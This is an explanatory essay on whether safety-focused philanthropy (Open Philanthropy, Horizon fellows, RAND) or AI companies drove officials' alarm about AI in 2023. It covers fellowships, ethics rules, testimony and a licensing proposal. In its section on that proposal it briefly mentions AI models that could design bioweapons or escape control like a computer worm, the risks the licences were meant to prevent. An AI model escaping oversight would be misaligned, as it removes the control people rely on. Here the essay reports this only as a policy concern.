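# Whether Safety Advocates or AI Companies Shaped Officials' Urgency about AI

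## The dispute over who made officials worry about AI

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2023 the British prime minister had warned of human extinction, several US senators had said that AI frightened them, and the British and US governments had signed an international declaration on the dangers of the most powerful systems. People who followed these events disagree about who persuaded the politicians.

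One explanation is that AI developers made officials worry. Executives of the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, met heads of government and described the dangers in person. The rival explanation is that the worry came from the safety network, a group of funders, fellowship programmes, think tanks and campaign groups that work to reduce the risk of AI causing harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Much of the network's money came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy.

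### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley Park summit

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The mood among politicians changed over the next three months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" by June, when Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI.

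In Washington, the busiest months came in the autumn. In September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held a closed meeting with technology executives, researchers and senators. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. At a September hearing, Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful about it, Politico reported late that year in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

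In October Sunak went further and pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on the 19th in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. A week later he gave a speech about humanity losing control to a "superintelligence" and possibly going extinct; Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom". On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later the summit opened at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

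Many officials resisted the focus on existential risk. Vice President Kamala Harris criticised it in a speech during her visit to the summit. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, told a House hearing in October that such risks were distractions out of science fiction and should not take priority over bias, privacy or disinformation.

ChatGPT's release makes it harder to tell whether advocacy made officials worry about AI. It gave officials their own reason to worry, and it gave developers and safety advocates a reason to approach them more often. Social scientists call such a factor a common cause. It affects both the advocacy and the worry, so the two can rise together even if neither produced the other.

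### Urgency, attention and policy

In this dispute, urgency means how serious and how near an official thinks the dangers of advanced AI are. A minister who thinks AI might end civilisation in two hundred years sees the danger as serious but not near, and will probably do nothing about it this year.

"Urgency" here does not cover the wish to build AI faster than a rival country. The two are easy to confuse because the same people are accused of promoting both. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), for example, described an "open-door policy" in the Biden White House for think tanks linked to the safety network, and complained that they had used it to cast AI as a new arms race. If this is accurate, it is evidence that the think tanks had access, but not that they made anyone more afraid of the technology.

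An outsider trying to influence an official might change whether the official pays attention to AI, how dangerous the official thinks it is, or which policy the official backs. Only the belief about danger is urgency, and the three often do not go together. After a Senate forum in October 2023, Schumer was paying attention to AI but had not decided how dangerous it was. He told reporters that some people in the room had thought catastrophe "not such a worry" and others had disagreed, so the Senate would look into it. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota and one of Schumer's lieutenants on AI, said that the thought of a biological war waged with AI kept him up at night, yet he would not significantly slow American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead.

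The bills an official supports are probably a poor measure of how much he fears AI, and the laws that pass are probably a poor measure of an advocate's influence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, is the best example because his record covers more than a year. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the newest systems and called for regulation. At a film screening that November, a campaigner urged him to restrict open-source models (models whose details the developer publishes), but he would not commit himself. By the following year he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress had to crack down at all. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he told Politico for *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, but he said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop before legislating.

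### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Most versions of the rival explanation center on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or effort. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In the early years, their donations often paid for mosquito nets, one of the cheapest known ways to save a life.

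Effective altruism also included concern about AI from early on. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) lists among the movement's sources the utilitarian ethics of Peter Singer, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and early research on AI's long-term impact at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The movement got from malaria to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as we do and, if humanity survives, may outnumber the living many times over. Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction could therefore do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. Critics such as Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reply that this reasoning puts heavy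 weight on very unlikely events.

Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that "effective altruism" names both a philosophy and a network of people who take it seriously. The network matters more for a question about influence, since a senator can take advice from one of its members without ever hearing the word "longtermism." Plenty of people with no connection to the movement also fear AI.

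Open Philanthropy is the movement's largest connection to Washington. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, mostly in partnership with Good Ventures, though it also reported more than $100 million from other donors in 2024.

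Estimates of how much of this money went to AI differ partly because they count different donors. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total is over $1 billion, but it combines several donors, including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Neither sum measures spending on persuading officials alone, since Open Philanthropy also pays for technical research, including about $16 million in grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

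### Why offices depend on outsiders

A member of Congress has a small staff that must cover everything from crop insurance to missile defence, and few of those aides have trained as scientists or engineers. Congress once had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972. The office's analysts wrote long studies for the committees for two decades, until a new Republican majority withdrew the money in 1995 and the office closed.

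Friends and critics of the safety network agree that this shortage of expertise let it into government, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in Washington, told Bordelon that government offices ought to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. But an office with nobody to check claims about AI is as open to a company's lobbyist as to a fellow, and the companies had far more lobbyists. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), federal lobbying in 2022 cost Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta almost $69 million between them.

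The safety network may have benefited from starting early. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who is sympathetic to the movement, said that groups like Open Philanthropy had started building a policy network nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, said that technologists who disagreed had no comparable funding or organisations. An early start matters a lot if Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, is right that Congress gives a technology one short burst of attention and then moves on.

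British ministers also sought outside advice, in at least one case from an AI developer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. He was also the guest at a cabinet meeting under the next government in November 2024, according to the New Statesman (2026).

### The rival explanation in five premises

People who blame or credit the safety network seldom set out their argument in steps. It needs five:

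1. The network was present. Its members worked in, or had regular access to, the offices that dealt with AI in 2023.
2. It carried warnings of catastrophe, and did not just supply general technical help or advice about China.
3. Contact of this kind changes officials' minds about how dangerous AI is.
4. It changed their minds more than the companies did.
5. The network is separate from the companies.

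The explanation fails if any one of these claims is false. If briefings and fellows do not change officials' minds, the network did not make them worry about AI. If briefings and fellows do change minds, but the companies' warnings counted for more, the network helped and the companies deserve most of the credit. If the network is really an arm of the industry, the two explanations are the same.

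Journalists have done the most to document the network's presence. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows work in these places for a limited time while an outside body pays or arranges their salaries. It is less clear what the fellows said once they arrived. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network ideologically homogeneous. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and that its fellows disagree about them.

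The evidence on persuasion is even thinner. One Washington researcher, speaking anonymously to Politico, thought the message persuaded people through repetition because it was "constantly in your face". But the same researcher said that policymakers soon forget a frightening briefing if it gives them nothing to act on, and Hanson had heard rumours that the advocates were struggling to get through because people found them arrogant and out of touch. Romney's fright is ambiguous evidence too. He said that testimony from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher with ties to effective altruism, and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which, taken literally, means he was afraid before they spoke. Similarly, offices that already worry about AI may be more likely to ask for a fellow, a problem researchers call selection, so worry in an office with a fellow may have been there before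 the fellow arrived.

Critics in 2023 who held the network responsible for officials' worry about AI often denied that it was separate from the AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the fellowships as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", and Lazzaro likewise treated them as a quiet operation by Silicon Valley. Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Open Philanthropy has always rejected this charge. Its spokesman Mike Levine called the idea that the funders or their grantees act for financial gain "misguided".

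### Who holds the explanation, and what hangs on it

Belief in the network's power crosses party lines. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism, remembers members asking years earlier how they could get politicians to take existential risk seriously, and thinks they have been "enormously successful". In Britain, Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* in September 2023, and Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". *The four fault lines in AI policy*, from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, drew on Bordelon's reporting to describe an interest group that had not existed in 2019. Policy people in Washington were divided, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. Some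 were alarmed by the billionaires' money, and others were glad that somebody was raising the longer-term risks.

Since 2025, members of the Trump administration have been the loudest in attributing officials' worry about AI to safety advocates. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Donald Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and its under secretary Emil Michael traced the push for AI safety to a "dystopian" ideology. That same week, Sacks also gave a different explanation, calling the alarm a political ploy by the major AI players, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

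Sacks's best-known argument is also about the public rather than officials. In November 2025 he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, set this beside a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. Whoever is right, a poll of citizens is weak evidence of what a senator believes or who convinced him.

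The answer matters because politicians already use it to decide which warnings to ignore. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. Dismissing a warning because of who promoted it is a mistake even if the history is correct, since, as Adelstein says, a rich donor's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against the risk. But the history does affect which remedy makes sense. If fellows and think tanks persuaded officials, the obvious remedy is full disclosure of where fellows come from, which David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, proposed to Bordelon. If the developers persuaded them, disclosure rules for fellows would miss most of the influence, and Congress would do better to look at its meetings with chief executives.

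## Fellows paid by philanthropy in Congress and the agencies

The first premise of the rival explanation is that the safety network was present in the offices that dealt with AI. In Washington, the best evidence for this is a fellowship that Open Philanthropy started in 2021 and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs. The two organisations published the fellows' names and host offices, so nobody seriously disputes that they were there. People disagree about who chose the fellows, who directed their work and whose interests they served.

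### From application to placement

Open Philanthropy took applications for the first class of fellows until September 2021. It offered to train people in policy work, help them find a full-time post in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, and fund that post for six months or a year.

Open Philanthropy chose this class of fellows with help from outside advisers. Zwetsloot, who ran the project, described the relationship with the funder as "really hands-off" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had no legal entity at first, so Open Philanthropy housed the programme for one cycle. Horizon now chooses the fellows. Its call for the 2027 class, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short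 paid work test.

According to the 2021 call, the programme was for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Open Philanthropy called managing those impacts one of its top priorities. To readers who knew effective altruism, "long-term" suggested catastrophic risk, though the phrase could also cover the study of automation and wages. The first class applied under this wording, but Horizon's own page no longer had it when Brendan Bordelon wrote about the fellowship for Politico in October 2023, and under the 2027 call, applicants need only knowledge of the technology and a wish to work in public service. Horizon may have widened its search once it was independent, or it may have dropped a phrase that attracted suspicion.

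For training, most of the first class spent about seven hours a week for eight weeks on readings, talks and exercises, then met for a weekend in Washington. The congressional fellows instead trained full time for three weeks with a partner organisation. The published descriptions of the curriculum include memo writing, policy analysis, the workings of government and the choice of a host office, but no teaching about the dangers of AI. Fellows also hear from guest speakers, but there is no public record of what those speakers say about AI.

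After training, Horizon introduces fellows to potential host offices and coaches them for interviews. The office decides whether to make an offer, and the fellow decides whether to accept. Demand for such fellows is high. Open Philanthropy reported that a similar programme, TechCongress, received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019. Most Horizon fellows now get more than one offer, according to Binghamton University.

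Selection can therefore happen twice, because an office has to want an AI specialist before it makes an offer, and a fellow with several offers will probably pick the office doing the most on AI. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before he took one of the first fellows.

During a placement, the outside organisation pays the fellow and the host supervises. Open Philanthropy paid some of the first fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and paid others through a think tank or partner. Horizon now pays a salary itself. The base rate was $105,000 in 2023 and is $130,000 for the 2027 class. Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, receive $78,000, and fellows in a new senior grade receive at least $190,000. Horizon says the host fully directs the fellow's work.

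Open Philanthropy had one way to influence the first class of fellows, since a second term required its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. But no published account describes it using that influence or giving a fellow instructions. If the fellowship did spread alarm about AI, it more likely did so through the fellows' existing beliefs and the friends and speakers they met during the program.

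### The first fifteen fellows

Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class, or about $191,000 for each of its 15 fellows. The money covered grants to the fellows and some of their hosts, and the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the programme had placed two people in Congress. Max Katz, an astrophysicist, joined Heinrich's office from the chipmaker Nvidia and supported the AI caucus. Julia Pan worked for the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. She had helped start-ups sell technology to the government and had earlier been a consumer-protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. A third AI fellow, Lisa Einstein, worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which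 protects federal networks.

Open Philanthropy's published biographies of the fellows are a rough guide to what they might have said about AI. Three of the 15, all of whom went to think tanks, had worked at institutes known for studying existential risk or the far future. These were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. None of the five fellows placed in government listed such a job. Several fellows had worked on more immediate problems. One of them, a junior fellow, had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

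The biographies fit badly with the idea that Open Philanthropy sent its most committed believers into the Senate. They also weaken the second premise, that the network carried warnings of catastrophe into government, at least for the year before officials became alarmed. However, a short biography can leave out a lot, and someone can fear extinction without having worked for an institute that studies it.

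### What the law allows

Press accounts often trace these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Lazzaro wrote that the Act lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government, and the same claim appears in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Act does allow this in the agencies, but apparently not in senators' offices.

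The Act lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. It defines federal agencies to include the executive branch, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not name the personal offices of members of Congress or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the legislative bodies already listed.

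Under the Act, the agency can repay all, some or none of a borrowed employee's salary, so a loan does not show who paid. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He is therefore an important link between the network and the White House. But documents released later show that he was on loan and that the government reimbursed his salary while he was an adviser, so he does not belong in a count of officials paid by philanthropy.

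Senate Rule 41 covers people who work in a Senate office for more than four weeks while an outsider pays them. Their supervisor must tell the Select Committee on Ethics who is paying and how much when the work starts, every quarter, and when it ends. Those who work full time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code forbids staff to push legislation mainly for their own financial gain, but it does not stop them from working on a subject that interests their funder.

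The House allows fellows who are on an established mid-career education programme and whose sponsor still pays them. Its ethics guidance says the arrangement should mainly educate the fellow and not give special interests an undue advantage. It also tells offices not to assign work that benefits the sponsor in any way other than by educating the fellow.

Outside pay for congressional staff is an old practice with established rules. Those rules are probably weakest on disclosure. A Senate report that names Horizon as the source of a salary meets the rule, even though it does not list who gave Horizon the money.

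### Politico's report of October 2023

Bordelon's article of 13 October 2023 brought national attention to the little-known Horizon fellowship. Bordelon found that Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana, the three senators Schumer relied on to help him write AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others were at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation.

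This is strong evidence that the fellows were present where AI policy was being made. There were few of them, but they worked in the offices writing the Senate's plans, and Bordelon reported that they were already taking part in negotiations over AI rules. Their duties gave them plenty of chances to be heard. Open Philanthropy had told applicants in 2021 to expect to research policy, brief members, prepare for hearings and draft legislation.

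The critics Bordelon interviewed had different complaints. David Skaggs wanted disclosure, while Tim Stretton saw a conflict of interest in letting people draft rules for a field in which their funder had a stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian objected to the message, asking what basis there was for predictions that AI would take over the world and how likely they were to come true.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, made the most specific charge. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the dominant AI firms, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy, because only a few companies could meet the requirements. This argument about who would gain from licensing holds whether or not Blumenthal's fellow had anything to do with the plan, so it isn't evidence that the fellow did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May.

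Open Philanthropy replied that it had no say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows. Its spokesman Mike Levine explained that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up an organisation and pay the salaries themselves. Open Philanthropy's claim is plausible for the fellows who arrived in 2023, and nothing published contradicts it. The claim is harder to reconcile with the first class, for which Open Philanthropy advertised in its own name, reviewed applications and paid some fellows directly, though Levine and Zwetsloot may both be right that the consultants made the decisions in practice.

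In its defence, Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations entirely direct what fellows do. Zwetsloot has also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes, and that some fellows from AI companies are quite critical of their former employers because of what they saw there.

These replies answer the charge that a donor was issuing orders, but donors can also have a more ordinary kind of influence by affecting who becomes an aide, even without a policy position. An aide who works entirely on the senator's priorities still decides which experts to call and which risks to put at the top of a memo.

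Some coverage overstated the secrecy. Lazzaro, summarising Bordelon's findings for Fortune, called the operation covert, but Open Philanthropy had posted the 2022 fellows' names and hosts on its website, along with the sum. A company lobbyist who knew to look could have found this information after meeting one of these aides in 2023.

### Company money in the same Senate offices

Seven weeks later, Bordelon reported on another group of fellows in *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. AAAS, the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, had set up a "rapid response" class of six AI specialists for the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35% of the money.

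The six worked for Heinrich, Rounds, the Senate Banking Committee, and Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Mark Kelly of Arizona. Heinrich and Rounds, two of Schumer's three lieutenants, therefore each had one fellow from Horizon and another from a programme that AI companies helped to fund. If either senator became more worried about AI that autumn, we cannot tell from the presence of a fellow which funder to credit.

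Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the rapid response class, so the safety network and the developers were paying for some of the same people. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile of Horizon's grant-making, lists that grant along with $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, another science policy nonprofit.

Funding alone doesn't show that the AAAS fellows spoke for the companies in the Senate, or that the Horizon fellows spoke for the safety network. Anyone who doubts that five companies could dictate what six scientists said, when most of the scientists' funding came from elsewhere, should have similar doubts about Open Philanthropy and Katz. Critics who think that money shapes an aide's outlook have to count the companies' fellows as well as Horizon's, and the two groups might have influenced the same senator in different directions.

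TechCongress is a useful comparison because it does a similar job without Horizon's origins in effective altruism. It places technologists in congressional offices and committees, where they advise on AI and other subjects, such as cybersecurity and intellectual property. It was running its 15th class in 2025, according to its *Where They're Serving*. By the end of that year it had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill, 35 of whom had become congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the latest took charge of AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican.

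Horizon has had a much smaller presence in Congress than this. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in members' offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Many lawmakers who wanted technical help evidently got it elsewhere. The party balance also counts against the idea that Horizon was a channel into the Democratic Party, although the count was made after the 2024 election and the fellows may have been spread differently in 2023.

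### Growth since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly. According to its job notice from early 2026, it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 in think tanks, Congress, the White House and several agencies, and expected to place 35 more that year. In July 2026 it was recruiting experienced specialists for a separate AI security programme, at salaries from $170,000 to more than $250,000, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). These specialists would work only in the executive branch. Two months later the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism, yet Horizon's call for 2027 listed the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself, among the places where its former fellows had found jobs.

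Most of these fellows arrived after Rishi Sunak's speeches, Chuck Schumer's forums and Joe Biden's executive order, so few of them can have had any part in the events of 2023. A figure of 80 or 100 fellows therefore greatly overstates the network's presence before the Bletchley Park summit, which is the period that matters here.

The growth does show that fellows can stay on after their fellowships end. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time work in policy or government. That figure probably includes think tanks, so it is not comparable with the 27% of TechCongress fellows who joined the staff of Congress. Einstein, from the first class, stayed at the cybersecurity agency and became its first chief AI officer in August 2024. The government was paying Einstein's salary by then, so a list of philanthropy-funded staff would have left out one of the programme's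 most successful placements.

Horizon's donors have also become harder to identify. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. But nearly 60% of the money came through organisations that run donor-advised funds, such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donors to these funds recommend where the money should go, but the public filings list the fund rather than the donor, so it is unclear whether any of this money also came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs.

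### Bills from offices that had a fellow

Reporters have looked for signs that fellows changed what Congress did, and the most suggestive case so far involves Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones when selling their most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellow's time there his office worked with Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond.

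If the fellow wrote the whole bill, that would show that a fellow can affect policy, which is more than anyone has documented for 2023. It would not show that Banks had come to fear AI, since a senator can support limits on chip sales purely to stay ahead of China. The profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions work in support of export controls, which could have the same motive. There is closer evidence of concern about catastrophe in the profile of a fellow at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, who studied whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. However, the profile does not include what the fellow's superiors thought of the research.

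Fellows also did much work unrelated to AI risk. One helped run the government's programme of free home tests for COVID-19. Others audited AI tools for fairness or studied digital infrastructure in Africa, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Some fellows have published essays opposing apocalyptic arguments about AI and heavy regulation. A fellow with those views might well have made a senator less worried about AI.

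No published report on the fellowships identifies a lawmaker who became more afraid of AI because of a fellow. This is unsurprising, because aides seldom describe their influence in public and senators have little reason to credit a junior employee. Rounds and others have talked about their fears without crediting a fellow. Any argument that the fellows made lawmakers more worried therefore has to rely on evidence of persuasion from elsewhere.

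In at least one office, bills on AI risk came before the AI fellow. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would make them keep the ability to shut down their models. He did not announce until October that he was hiring an AI fellow for the next Congress (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). Apparently no other House member had ever directly recruited someone to work only on AI. Moran is recruiting the fellow himself, without Horizon, so the case is not evidence about philanthropy. But a researcher who looked at his office in 2027 could easily mistake the fellow for the cause of his concern about AI.

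## Think tanks and advocacy groups that advised and lobbied officials

Fellows advise senators mostly in private, but think tanks and campaign groups testify in public, publish proposals and register their lobbyists, so there is a much better record of what these groups told officials in 2023. That record supports the second premise of the rival explanation, that the safety network carried warnings of catastrophe into government, more strongly than anything known about the fellows. It is harder to tell whether officials needed the warnings.

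### RAND and the Senate

The most important of these organisations was the RAND Corporation, a think tank rather than a campaign group. RAND has done research for the US government for 75 years and runs four government-funded research centres. It is relevant to this dispute mainly because of Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, and Jeff Alstott, who was a senior information scientist there. Both had worked at IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, and then on technology policy in the Biden White House.

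Matheny had also founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). While at the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan on loan from the centre. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

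Some of the network's people were officials before ChatGPT came out, which complicates the idea that outsiders persuaded officials. If Matheny and Buchanan already worried about AI when they took their jobs, they brought part of the White House's concern with them.

Open Philanthropy began funding RAND's work on emerging technology in April 2023. It gave RAND more than $15 million in grants that year, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which relied on Politico's reporting. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) describes a further $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he put into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. It later made two more grants on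 the same terms, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $2.5 million in May 2025.

A donor that lets the recipient decide how to spend the money is probably backing a person whose judgement it already trusts. The timing also suggests that the money did not buy the warnings, since Matheny told a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, before the first of these grants, that AI was moving faster than government could adapt. He added in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) that the expertise needed to assess the technology was concentrated in private companies.

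He was blunter on 19 April, when he told the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences. RAND published the testimony as Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later used the same phrase about a biological war waged with AI. This is one of the closest matches between what the network told a senator and what the senator said he feared. But "keeps me up at night" is a common phrase, and Rounds could have picked up the worry about bioweapons from many other people that year.

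Alstott testified on 19 September before a Homeland Security subcommittee. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists three witnesses: Alstott, Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, and the head of Matheny's former centre at Georgetown. Two of the three worked for organisations with large Open Philanthropy grants.

Alstott (2023) told the senators in his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, that existing AI models could already help terrorists and other non-state groups conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He said that without safeguards, better models would keep lowering the barriers until one person acting alone could kill millions.

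Alstott's claim was urgent in both senses, because he described a danger that was very serious and had already begun. He was warning of catastrophe rather than giving general technical help. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said this hearing had underscored his fright.

### The licensing proposal

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned paper from about the spring of 2023, shows what people with these fears wanted the government to do. It proposed requiring a licence for anyone gathering more than about 1,000 of the chips used to make powerful AI. Developers would need a second licence before a very large training run and a third before releasing the finished model.

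The reasoning was that publishing a model is as easy as uploading a file, so the government can control release only if it knows who is training models, and it can know that only if it knows who has the chips. To get a training licence, a developer would have to show that its methods reduced the chance of the model designing bioweapons or escaping like a computer worm.

The paper has no named author, but it closely resembles Alstott's testimony. Both texts list bioweapons, cyberweapons and nuclear weapons, followed by "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". Two people are unlikely to have written those words independently, so probably either the texts share an author or one writer borrowed from the other.

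The proposal also discussed what a president could do without Congress. One option was a section of the Defense Production Act of 1950 that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The paper called this use of the law "novel, though credible". It would have covered tracking chips and perhaps training runs, but not requiring licences.

Although the paper came from safety advocates, it cited AI developers' own calls for oversight as part of its case for government action. An official who found it convincing might have been responding to the advocates, to the companies, or to the fact that they agreed.

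### Did the executive order adopt all six recommendations?

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, based its reporting rules for developers on the Defense Production Act.

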